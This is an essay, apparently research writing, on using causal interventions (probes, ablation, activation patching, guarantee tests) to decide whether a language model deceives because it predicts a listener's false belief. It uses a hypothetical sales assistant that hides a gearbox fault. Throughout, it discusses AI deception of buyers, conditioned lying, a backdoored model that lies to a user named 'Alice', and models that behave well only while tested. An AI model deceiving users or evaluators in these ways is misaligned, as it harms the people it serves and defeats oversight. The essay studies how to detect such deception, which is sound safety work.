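# Testing by causal intervention whether a model misleads because it predicts a false belief

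## Misleading someone because they will believe something false

On most philosophical accounts, deception is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, make false statements for many reasons. AI safety researchers want to know which of those statements count as deception, because a system that misleads people on purpose could also mislead the people who test it. Whether a statement counts as deception depends on why the model produced it. Researchers can now read and alter some of a model's internal states while it writes a reply, so experiments might help explain why it made a false statement.

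Suppose a used-car dealership runs a sales assistant built on a language model. Before any customer arrives, the dealership gives the model a block of text (a system prompt) that includes the workshop's inspection notes. According to the notes, one car has a faulty gearbox. A buyer asks whether that car has any problems, and the assistant replies, "No, there are no problems with it." The buyer believes the reply and pays full price. He is the listener, meaning the person or system that receives the message and may be misled by it. Saying that the assistant knows about the gearbox need only mean that the information is in its input and that the same model would report the fault if a mechanic from the workshop asked about the car.

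### The because clause

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* gives a rougher version, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Under both definitions, the assistant would only have attempted deception if the buyer hadn't believed the gearbox was sound. A true statement can also deceive. "We serviced that gearbox in March" could be true and still leave the buyer thinking the gearbox is sound, so a detector that catches only false statements would miss it. Philosophers have amended the details of these definitions. One of Carson's also covers keeping someone in a false belief, which would include a buyer who had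 assumed the car was fine before he asked.

"Intentionally" is the hardest part to check. Mahon gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say she has deceived him by accident. Many others hold that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not.

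Someone who says what they know is false, and knows that people may well believe it, might still not meet the definition of deception. Carson imagines a witness to a murder who testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, for fear that the defendant will kill him. The testimony saves his life whether or not the jury believes it, so Carson treats the jury's false belief as an unintended side effect. Mahon, who reviewed Carson's 2010 book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is less sure. Carson also holds that a liar invites people to believe him, and Mahon does not see how the witness can invite the jury to believe something without intending that they do. Whichever of them is right, the case isolates the because clause of the definition, which requires the deceiver to act because the act will produce a false belief.

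Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply the "because" clause to AIs. They reserve their highest level of deception for an entity that acts because of the effect on someone else's mental state, like a poker player who bluffs and would play differently if he had other beliefs about his opponent. "Because" and "intention" have subtle formal definitions, but roughly, in the car case, the seller's expectation that the buyer would think the car sound must have helped cause the "No".

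### Other ways to arrive at "No"

The assistant may be mistaken. Perhaps the inspection notes cover forty cars and the model mixes up two of them. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* describes a model whose training text included forum posts claiming that a seahorse emoji exists. The model tells a user that it exists and links to a post as proof. This misleads the user, but the reply agrees with what the model's internal states represent as true. A prompt can have the same effect. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that the prompt had changed the model's belief about its own identity. A line in the dealership's prompt such as "every car on our lot is in perfect condition" might override the inspection notes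 in the same way.

The "No" may also have been chance. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece it computes the probability of every candidate given the text so far, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software around the model then draws one at random according to these probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.95 and "No" has 0.03, about three buyers in a hundred will read that the car is fine. This explanation is the easiest to rule out, since anyone with access to the model can regenerate the reply a hundred times. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) notes that an agent that is making things up gives answers that vary widely in meaning from draw to draw, while one with wrong information in its weights gives much the same answer each time. A deceptive character may be just as consistent, so repeated "No" answers rule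 out little besides chance.

Training can also make misleading a habit. Suppose the dealership rewarded the model for closed sales, and answering "No" to "any problems?" closed sales, so training strengthened that answer. Buyers' false beliefs help explain why the habit formed, but when the model replies, it need not compute anything about what this buyer will think. This is conditioned deception, misleading output produced as a learned response to cues, without using any prediction about the listener's belief. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to the garden before. They also cite a model that other researchers fine-tuned (trained further) to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice.

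A model may also mislead someone because of an instruction. If the prompt contains "tell customers our cars have no problems", the model may just be complying. The influence of an instruction can also be less obvious. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the user says he needs the right answer to a multiple-choice question to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained, in the same reply, that it was trying to disrupt his plan. A reply meant to fool the user would be unlikely to include that explanation. Smith and colleagues think the wrong letter was more likely a compromise between a trained tendency to refuse and the instruction to give a single letter.

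Last, the model may be playing a part. An actor who speaks false lines on stage deceives nobody if he does not intend the audience to believe them. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty in models, in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. The model's reply included descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as in a short story. Shanahan and colleagues go much further, arguing that everything a dialogue agent does is role-play and that it never literally intends to deceive. They were writing about models before fine-tuning, and said it was unclear how fine-tuning affects their argument.

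Role-play is a difficult alternative explanation to rule out, because a role can itself call for misleading someone. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a dishonest car dealer. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the agent has to mislead A about the age and B about the mileage. A model could do that by working out what each buyer will believe, in which case the prediction causes the reply even though the model is playing a role. It could also write "No" without predicting any belief, because used-car salesmen in fiction usually say that.

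Why the model misled him matters little to the man with the broken gearbox. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whose definition Thormann discusses, would call the reply deceptive on its effects alone, since it tends to move the listener away from what he would believe if he had all the relevant information and time to think. Thormann replies that the source of the behaviour affects how dangerous it is, because a system that predicts beliefs can fit its story to each listener and so will succeed more often than one that misleads out of habit. Smith and colleagues add that developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, whereas a system that models its testers may behave well while it is being measured.

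### What the transcript leaves open

The transcript of the sale is the same in all of these cases. It shows what the model wrote in one set of circumstances, but explaining why the model misled the buyer also requires knowing what it would have written in others. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend changing the prompt and watching the behaviour. The dog can be tested with an owner who is plainly sceptical; if it keeps whining, that suggests a habit. The assistant can be tested with a buyer who mentions that he has read the inspection notes. If it still answers "No", the reply looks like a reflex. If it admits the fault, the reply seems to depend on what the buyer can come to believe.

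The new prompt doesn't show that the model predicts beliefs, because it differs from the old one in its wording as well as in the buyer's state of mind. A model that had learned to deny any fault the customer has not brought up would admit the gearbox fault to this buyer and deny it to the other. It would also handle buyers A and B correctly, using only the text and without predicting anyone's beliefs. More prompts can make such a rule less plausible, but each one also adds new verbal cues.

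Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a line such as "if I say no, he will think the gearbox is fine" would be strong evidence that the model is misleading him because it predicts he will believe something false. Smith and colleagues accept labels based on this reasoning as sound for 2025 models. They also point out that the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that anyone who relies on it will label every deception that the model doesn't write out as innocent.

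### Inside the model

The model gets from the question to the "No" by processing tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head might carry something about "faulty" from the inspection notes to the point where the reply begins. The rest of the layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed during a particular run are called activations. They depend on the input, unlike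 the weights, which are fixed after training.

A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and researchers have found that some kinds of information correspond to directions in that space. The further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. To find a direction, they fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to activations from examples with and without the property. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of each of 800 true and 800 false statements. They then had models play historical characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted the luminiferous aether. The models' answers changed to suit the character, but the probe's readings moved little. Even fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers written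 in character raised the probe's score for falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. So a model can answer as if it believes a falsehood while its internal states still represent the claim as closer to false.

A probe can show that an outside observer can read information from a model's internal state, but not that the model uses that information. For example, the buyer's surname may be readable from the activations when the assistant replies, yet have no influence on what it writes about the gearbox. Thormann takes up a criterion that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein call Use, which says that an internal state counts as something like a belief only if it helps generate the output.

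The label on a probe can also be wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. In one of them, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. They ran eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on three such sets, and every probe failed at least one. Many tracked whether the text followed instructions, or how probable it was, instead of whether it was true. A direction labelled "the buyer will think the car is sound" could likewise turn out to mean "the customer sounds satisfied".

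Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal states to find out what information it uses. Ablation removes the information in an internal state, for example by replacing the state with its average over many inputs. If the reply then changes, it depended on something in that state.

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run, such as one in which the buyer has read the inspection notes and will not believe a denial. The researcher changes nothing else in the first run, so any difference in the reply is caused by the replacement.

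Thormann describes a 2024 experiment in which Yang, Sun and Buzsáki prompted models either to lie or to answer honestly. When they replaced late-layer activations from the lying runs with activations from the honest runs, the models answered honestly, so the models had been using the replaced activations to lie. But the models had been told to lie, and the result is equally consistent with a model following that instruction and a model trying to give a listener a false belief. Thormann proposes looking for a more specific target, a state that represents another agent acquiring a false belief, and intervening on that.

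The used-car example involves three separate claims: that some state in the model carries the prediction that the buyer will think the gearbox is sound, that this state helps cause the "No", and that the assistant intends to deceive him. A probe gives evidence about the first claim and an intervention about the second, but the third needs further argument even if both methods succeed. The intervention has to test whether the reply would change if a researcher changed only the prediction of the buyer's false belief.

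## What "because" means in definitions of deception

Suppose a researcher changes only the assistant's prediction of what the buyer will believe, and the "No" turns into an admission. The prediction then helped cause the "No", but whether the assistant said it *because* the buyer would be misled depends on the definition of deception. On one reading, "because" means that the assistant would have answered differently if its answer had not affected the buyer's belief. On another, it means that the habit of answering "No" exists because earlier buyers believed it, whatever happens inside the model today. Testing these readings requires different experiments, and the second requires an experiment on the model's training.

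### The guarantee test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take the first approach. Roughly, a person who acts intends an outcome if he would not have chosen that action had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. To work out what he would have done instead, they assume he maximises expected utility, which means he picks the action whose possible results, weighted by their probabilities, are worth most to him.

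*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. In its first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway. So he intended the payout, and the damage to the car was a side effect.

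This is a guarantee test. It fixes an outcome so that it occurs whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent still acts the same way. Carson's frightened witness denies having seen the murder so that the defendant won't kill him. He would still deny it if the jury were certain to believe the denial whatever he said. By this test, the witness did not intend the false belief, as Carson also holds. The result is different for the sales assistant, at least if it says "No" to get the sale. If the buyer were going to think the gearbox was sound regardless, the assistant would not need to say "No", because it could admit the fault and still sell the car.

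The assistant may care only about the sale and still intend the false belief. Ward and colleagues describe a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has to get the beans and operate the espresso machine first. It would skip any step somebody had already done, so by their definition it intends each step as well as the coffee. A false belief can likewise be a step towards a sale.

Their full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes in a set Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which, in slightly simplified notation,

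EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W),

and if nothing can be dropped from Y or W without making the inequality false. EU stands for expected utility, the average value to the agent over everything that might happen. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it actually follows. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if somebody arranged for the outcomes in Y to turn out as they would have under π. W lists the circumstances, or settings, in which that arrangement applies.

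Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the assistant and an honest answer is worth 1. Saying "No" brings in the sale, for a total of 10, while admitting the fault loses it, for a total of 1. If the buyer's belief were fixed at "the gearbox is sound", the assistant could admit the fault and still make the sale, for a total of 11. The inequality 10 ≤ 11 holds, so the assistant intends the false belief. For the witness, suppose survival is worth 10, honest testimony 1 and the jury's belief nothing. With that belief fixed, telling the truth is still worth only 1. The inequality 10 ≤ 1 fails, so the witness does not intend the jury's belief.

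The settings matter because an agent often can't tell whether its action will make a difference. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to steer enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal never arrives and a submarine heads for the mines by chance. The spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he signalled. Likewise, an assistant that says "No" to everyone intentionally misleads only the buyers whose belief depends on the answer.

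Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own 2018 definition of intending a particular outcome goes wrong here, because it requires the outcome to be the best one that could result from the agent's policy. Suppose an app recommends addictive videos to keep people watching, and the best result for the app is a user who falls asleep with it running. The app can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under this definition it intends only that result and not the watching that its recommendations cause.

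### More than one reason

A simple guarantee test fails when an agent has two reasons for an action and either would be enough. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would give the absurd result that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove his reason to act. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intended both. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, the set would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

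The sales assistant could also have two reasons. Suppose the dealership instructs it in the prompt to deny all faults, and that obeying is worth 6, the sale 6 and an honest answer 5. Saying "No" is then worth 12. If the buyer's false belief is guaranteed, admitting the fault is worth 11, so the assistant still says "No". The same is true if only the credit for obedience is guaranteed. If both are guaranteed, admitting the fault is worth 17, so the assistant admits it. The assistant therefore intends the false belief, but a researcher who guaranteed only the belief would have seen no change and might have concluded that the assistant was only obeying the prompt.

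The result also depends on the reference set, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's term for the alternatives the researcher compares the action with. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he took it for both reasons, but compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he took it only to impress her. Instead of answering "No", the assistant could admit the fault, change the subject or tell the buyer to ask a mechanic. Its reason for choosing "No" over a full admission may differ from its reason for choosing "No" over an evasion.

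### Testing GPT-4 by prompt

Nobody knows what a language model's utilities are, or whether it has any, so we can't calculate the two sides of the inequality for one. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if fixing that outcome in its environment changes its policy, subject to the same rule about smallest sets.

The two versions provably agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that after any change to its environment it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility. It must also keep its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption can fail for a dishonest assistant. If the assistant values only the sale, then "Yes" and "No" are worth 10 each once the buyer's false belief is guaranteed. The assistant has no reason to switch, so it may keep saying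 "No" even though it meets the definition of intending the false belief. The test works better on a model that prefers honesty when lying gains it nothing.

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to game-playing agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. By this test, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not. Ward and colleagues add that checking every possible set of outcomes is infeasible, so strictly the first result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason.

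The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT-4, fixing outcomes by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if he suggested a banana, but kept hinting if he suggested an apple.

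The third test gave a wrong result. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4". Because adding it changed GPT-4's behaviour, the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives.

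Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations, both consistent with the same behaviour. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach him about C-4. Or it may have already recognised the text, and the mention of C-4 led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. In that case, they say, the original translation may have been intentional.

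As with the buyer who mentions the inspection notes, the new wording may itself have changed the reply. A model that has learned to refuse requests mentioning C-4 would refuse this one whatever it predicted about the user's knowledge. The aspirin result has the same weakness, since a model might have learned which advice usually follows the news that an ambulance is coming. Testing the sales assistant by prompt would be harder still. The prompt would need a sentence like "this buyer will think the gearbox is sound whatever you tell him", which draws attention to the gearbox and sounds like a test. The assistant might also not believe it.

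Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is roughly robustly optimal because it adapts to new prompts across many kinds of task, but they concede that it is unclear how far this holds for language models. Even a perfectly rational agent would fail this kind of test if the experimenter's sentence changed two of its beliefs about the situation at once.

### Wanting the belief or wanting the sale

A guarantee test needs an outcome to fix, and in one formal definition of deception that outcome is the target's decision, not the false belief. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) turns Carson's definition into three conditions. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the claim and it is false, and the signaller does not believe it. To avoid disputes about mental states,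 the paper defines belief by behaviour. The target believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false.

In the main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. A weak defender gets 1 from retreating and 2 from avoiding an attack. The other side attacks anyone who retreats, so a weak defender stands its ground, and the other side acts as if the defender were strong. If the other side were guaranteed not to attack, the weak defender could retreat and get 3 instead of 2, which shows that it stands its ground to prevent the attack. It could also retreat and get 3 if the other side were guaranteed to believe it was strong, since the other side doesn't attack a defender it thinks is strong. So in this example the defender intends both to influence the other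 side's decision and to cause its false belief.

They can also differ. Suppose the assistant never mentions the gearbox and instead offers a year's free servicing to close the deal. The buyer accepts, and also infers from the offer that the dealership must trust the car. The servicing would have persuaded him even if he had never thought about the gearbox, but he would not have bought the car if he had known about the fault. The assistant intended the sale, the buyer has a false belief, and the assistant does not share it, so all three conditions hold. But the assistant would still have offered the servicing if the buyer had been certain to think the gearbox sound anyway. On the traditional definition, the false belief is therefore a side effect, and what the dealership did wrong was keep quiet about the fault.

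Ward, Toni and Belardinelli do seem to want deception to require an intended false belief. In another of their examples, one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, and noise in the signal gives the receiver a false belief. They say this isn't deception because the signaller did not intend the false belief, although their first condition mentions only the decision. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, more explicitly defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The servicing case doesn't meet this definition, because the buyer's false belief is not a means to anything.

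The difference affects which internal state an experimenter should alter. One state in the assistant might represent "the customer will buy the car", and another might represent "the customer will think the gearbox is sound". If changing the first makes the assistant admit the fault instead of saying "No", then it said "No" to make the sale, but honest salesmen also act to make sales. Only changing the second tests whether the predicted false belief was part of the reason for the answer.

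### Reasons that lie in the past

Many animals deceive, apparently without intending anything. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of females of another genus, then eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, propose a single definition covering both fireflies and people. They count a state as deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation (or to prevent someone from acquiring a piece of information) and it does so. By function they mean the effect that explains why the thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because they pump blood. The fireflies' flashes exist because they misled males in the past.

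This separates deception from error without mentioning intentions. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the others, but alarm calls exist because they were often accurate. Artiga and Paternotte also consider a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They say this would be more like a collective error than deception, because the misuse did not spread through its misleading effect. So two animals could behave identically even though only one of them is deceptive.

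*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) gives a minimal definition that an entity can also meet because of its history. An entity is capable of deception if it can behave in a way that causes false beliefs, and the behaviour occurs because those beliefs further the entity's goals. As Thormann explains, Dung counts as a goal anything that is useful to ascribe in order to predict behaviour, and the goal need not help select the action. An opossum that plays dead therefore qualifies, because predators' false beliefs help it survive. Dung meant this as a first step, to be followed by measures of how skilful a deceiver is and how much it knows about its situation.

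On this reading, conditioned deception would count as deception, since a "No" that training strengthened because buyers believed it has the function of misleading them. Altering the model's activations can't confirm or refute that the reply has this function. A second assistant could have identical weights by accident rather than from training on sales. Every ablation and patch would have the same effect on both assistants, but only the first has a history that gives its reply a function. To test the historical claim, a researcher would have to experiment on training, for example by training a copy with simulated buyers who never believe a denial and seeing whether the habit still develops.

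The historical reading can also depend on present intentions. When President Clinton said "I did not have sexual relations with that woman", the sentence had no long record of fooling people. Artiga and Paternotte say that its function came from what Clinton intended when he said it. For deceivers of that kind, their account again raises the questions of what the deceiver intends at the time and what an experimenter could alter.

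### States that work together

Thormann's definition, which he describes as work in progress, specifies the internal states that an experimenter should look for. It requires only "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" (for "generalized"), which are weaker than human beliefs and desires, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have the human kind. These states together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one changes the behaviour. A thermostat barely qualifies, because its temperature reading and target setting can vary independently, but an animal's warning call that always triggers the same flight does not, because the alarm and the urge to flee cannot vary separately.

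An entity strategically deceives someone, under this definition, if three conditions hold:

- **S1.** Its behaviour causes the other party to g-believe something false, or prevents them from g-believing the truth.
- **S2.** It g-believes that the claim is false.
- **S3.** The behaviour results from two of its states working together in the way they function to: (a) a g-desire that the other party g-believe the claim, and (b) a g-belief that this behaviour will make them do so.

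For the sales assistant, S1 is the buyer's mistake, S2 is the information about the gearbox, and S3 is the "because" clause. If only S2 and S3 hold, perhaps because the buyer was too suspicious to be misled, the assistant has attempted to deceive him.

An example from Thormann shows why S2 needs its own test. Mary's phone has the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. John mocks her for this, and she shows him the phone to stop him, which convinces him that it is Tuesday. She wanted him to believe this, and she would not have needed to show him the phone if he were going to believe it anyway. She therefore intended the belief by the guarantee test, but she did not deceive him, because she mistakenly believed it herself. An assistant that had misread the inspection notes could pass the same test. Altering its prediction of the buyer's belief might well change its reply,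 because its goal is for him to believe what it represents as true. The researcher has to check separately that the model represents the gearbox as faulty.

Part (b) of S3 requires a predicted-belief representation, an internal state that encodes what the listener will believe if the model gives a particular reply. Researchers could test that part by altering this state and checking whether the reply changes. Part (a) is harder to test. Researchers have found activation patterns that appear when a prompt tells a model to deceive or gives it a reason to, and Thormann treats these as candidates for g-desires. But he says it is not yet clear that they cause misleading replies only when the model also predicts that the reply will mislead. Showing that would take at least four conditions, with the candidate g-desire and the predicted-belief representation each left alone or altered in every combination.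 If the two states work together, the prediction "he will think the gearbox is sound" should make the assistant more likely to answer "No" when its g-desire is for him to think so, and less likely when its g-desire is for him to be well informed.

Thormann uses "function" in the same historical sense as Artiga and Paternotte, so intervention experiments cannot test that part of his definition. He thinks this matters little in practice, because it would be a huge coincidence if states this useful had arisen for some other reason. That seems right for a model that uses its predictions across many listeners and topics, but less convincing for a single state that affects only one kind of reply.

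### Running the guarantee test inside a model

Of these readings, the counterfactual one best matches an intervention on activations. Ward and colleagues define intention relative to the agent's own beliefs about the world, and a researcher who had found where the assistant represents its predictions of the buyer's beliefs could change those predictions directly. She would leave the prompt alone and overwrite the prediction for an admission, so that the assistant predicted "he will think the gearbox is sound" whether it admitted the fault or denied it. If the assistant then admitted the fault, the buyer's false belief was among its reasons for denying it before, unless the intervention changed its answer through some accidental side effect.

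If the assistant still said "No", she could not yet conclude that the belief played no part. The prompt might have given it a second reason to say "No", which she could test by holding both outcomes fixed at once. The assistant might also have no preference for honesty even when nothing was at stake, which she could check by asking it about a fault that wouldn't affect the sale.

The experiment also assumes there is a state to overwrite. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the connection between a model's intentional states and the variables in its algorithm a significant open problem. In the simplest case, each intentional state corresponds to one variable inside the model, which the researcher can alter. Without this correspondence, the assistant might still meet the counterfactual definition, but the researcher would have no single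 prediction to change.

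## Finding where a model represents what its listener will believe

A current-belief representation is an internal state that carries what the listener believes now. Testing the "because" clause requires a predicted-belief representation, which carries what the listener will believe after the reply. Suppose the buyer suspects the gearbox is faulty but would accept a denial. His current belief is "faulty", and his predicted belief after "No" is "sound". If a researcher altered the current-belief representation by mistake, the reply might change only because the buyer no longer seemed worried, which would be little evidence of why the assistant had said "No".

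Researchers have found representations of current beliefs in several models, mostly the beliefs of characters in stories. There is also evidence that models represent some of their own words before writing them. A representation of what a listener will believe would have to combine these two kinds of representation, since it concerns another person's mind and an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Training a probe for someone else's belief

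In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories from the BigToM dataset. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. They then gave each text two labels, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether Noor believed it.

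They ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they fitted a probe that estimates the probability that Noor believes the statement:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the head's list of numbers, w is a direction in the space of such lists, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The researchers then measured the probe's accuracy on stories they had not used to fit it.

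Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names, so neither fact alone is enough to predict the label. The probe can't work out the label from the two facts separately, because it only adds up weighted numbers. If it predicts the labels correctly, the model has probably already combined the facts.

Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that handles video as well as text. A linear probe could read the main character's belief from many of its heads.

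Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral used this information by steering it, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal states to push its behaviour one way. They added a direction to each of the heads with the most accurate probes and asked two-option questions about what the character believed.

| Direction added | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when she missed it | Both correct |
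|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "she believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "she believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with what was true even when the character couldn't have known it. Steering along the direction for her belief alone didn't help, even though the probes had read that belief well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the truth overwhelmed it. Steering along the direction that separated her belief from the truth did change the answers. A researcher who found a good probe for the buyer's belief and steered along its direction could therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the assistant ignored the buyer's belief.

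The results for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, are less convincing. Steering with the combined direction raised its accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character had missed the change, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when she had seen it. DeepSeek got both questions right for 38% of the stories, compared with 37% before. The steering seems to have pushed the model towards one kind of answer without making it better at telling the two situations apart.

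Zhu and colleagues also tried the combined direction on questions about what the character would do next. In cases where she had missed the change, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the direction captures something more general than how to answer questions containing the word "believe".

### Looking a belief up when it is needed

Noor's story came with a statement about the milk, so the probes may have picked up a judgement that Mistral formed only when it read that statement. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief. They mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories in each experiment. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model must state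 what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind to appear. It stores the markers for the character and the container together with the drink. To answer a question, the model uses the markers in the question to find the position of the right drink ("the second one"), then uses that position to fetch the drink itself. They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

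Activation patching gave evidence for this. The original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the answer was coffee. In another story, the answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the internal state at the last token from the other story into the original. When they did this at layers after 56, the model answered "tea". At layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories, because the state at those layers carried "the first drink" rather than "tea".

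If the sales assistant works in a similar way, it may not represent "the buyer thinks the gearbox is sound" until the buyer asks about the gearbox. Even then, for several layers it might hold only a reference to something he said earlier, such as "the claim in the advert he read". A probe for his belief in those layers could miss a state that was already determining the reply.

The researchers also added sentences about whether one character could see what the other did. They patched internal states from a version of the story in which she could see into one in which she could not. A successful patch changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the tokens of the added sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, patching worked only when it included both groups. Prakash and colleagues explain that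 the model was matching a reference in one group of tokens with a copy in the other, so changing only one broke the match.

These characters are mostly ignorant of a fact, whereas a buyer who believes a false denial is mistaken about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which includes false beliefs. But in all of these stories the text already contains the events that shaped the belief, so the model never has to predict what somebody will believe because of its own next sentence.

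### Representing the actual user

The buyer also differs from Bob and Carla in talking to the model, which has to infer things about him from his messages. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to read and rewrite such inferences. They had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained one small component to compress the model's internal state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, and another to insert these numbers into a second copy of the model. The second copy was given only the questions, so it could match the first copy's answers only by using the information about the user in the 128 numbers.

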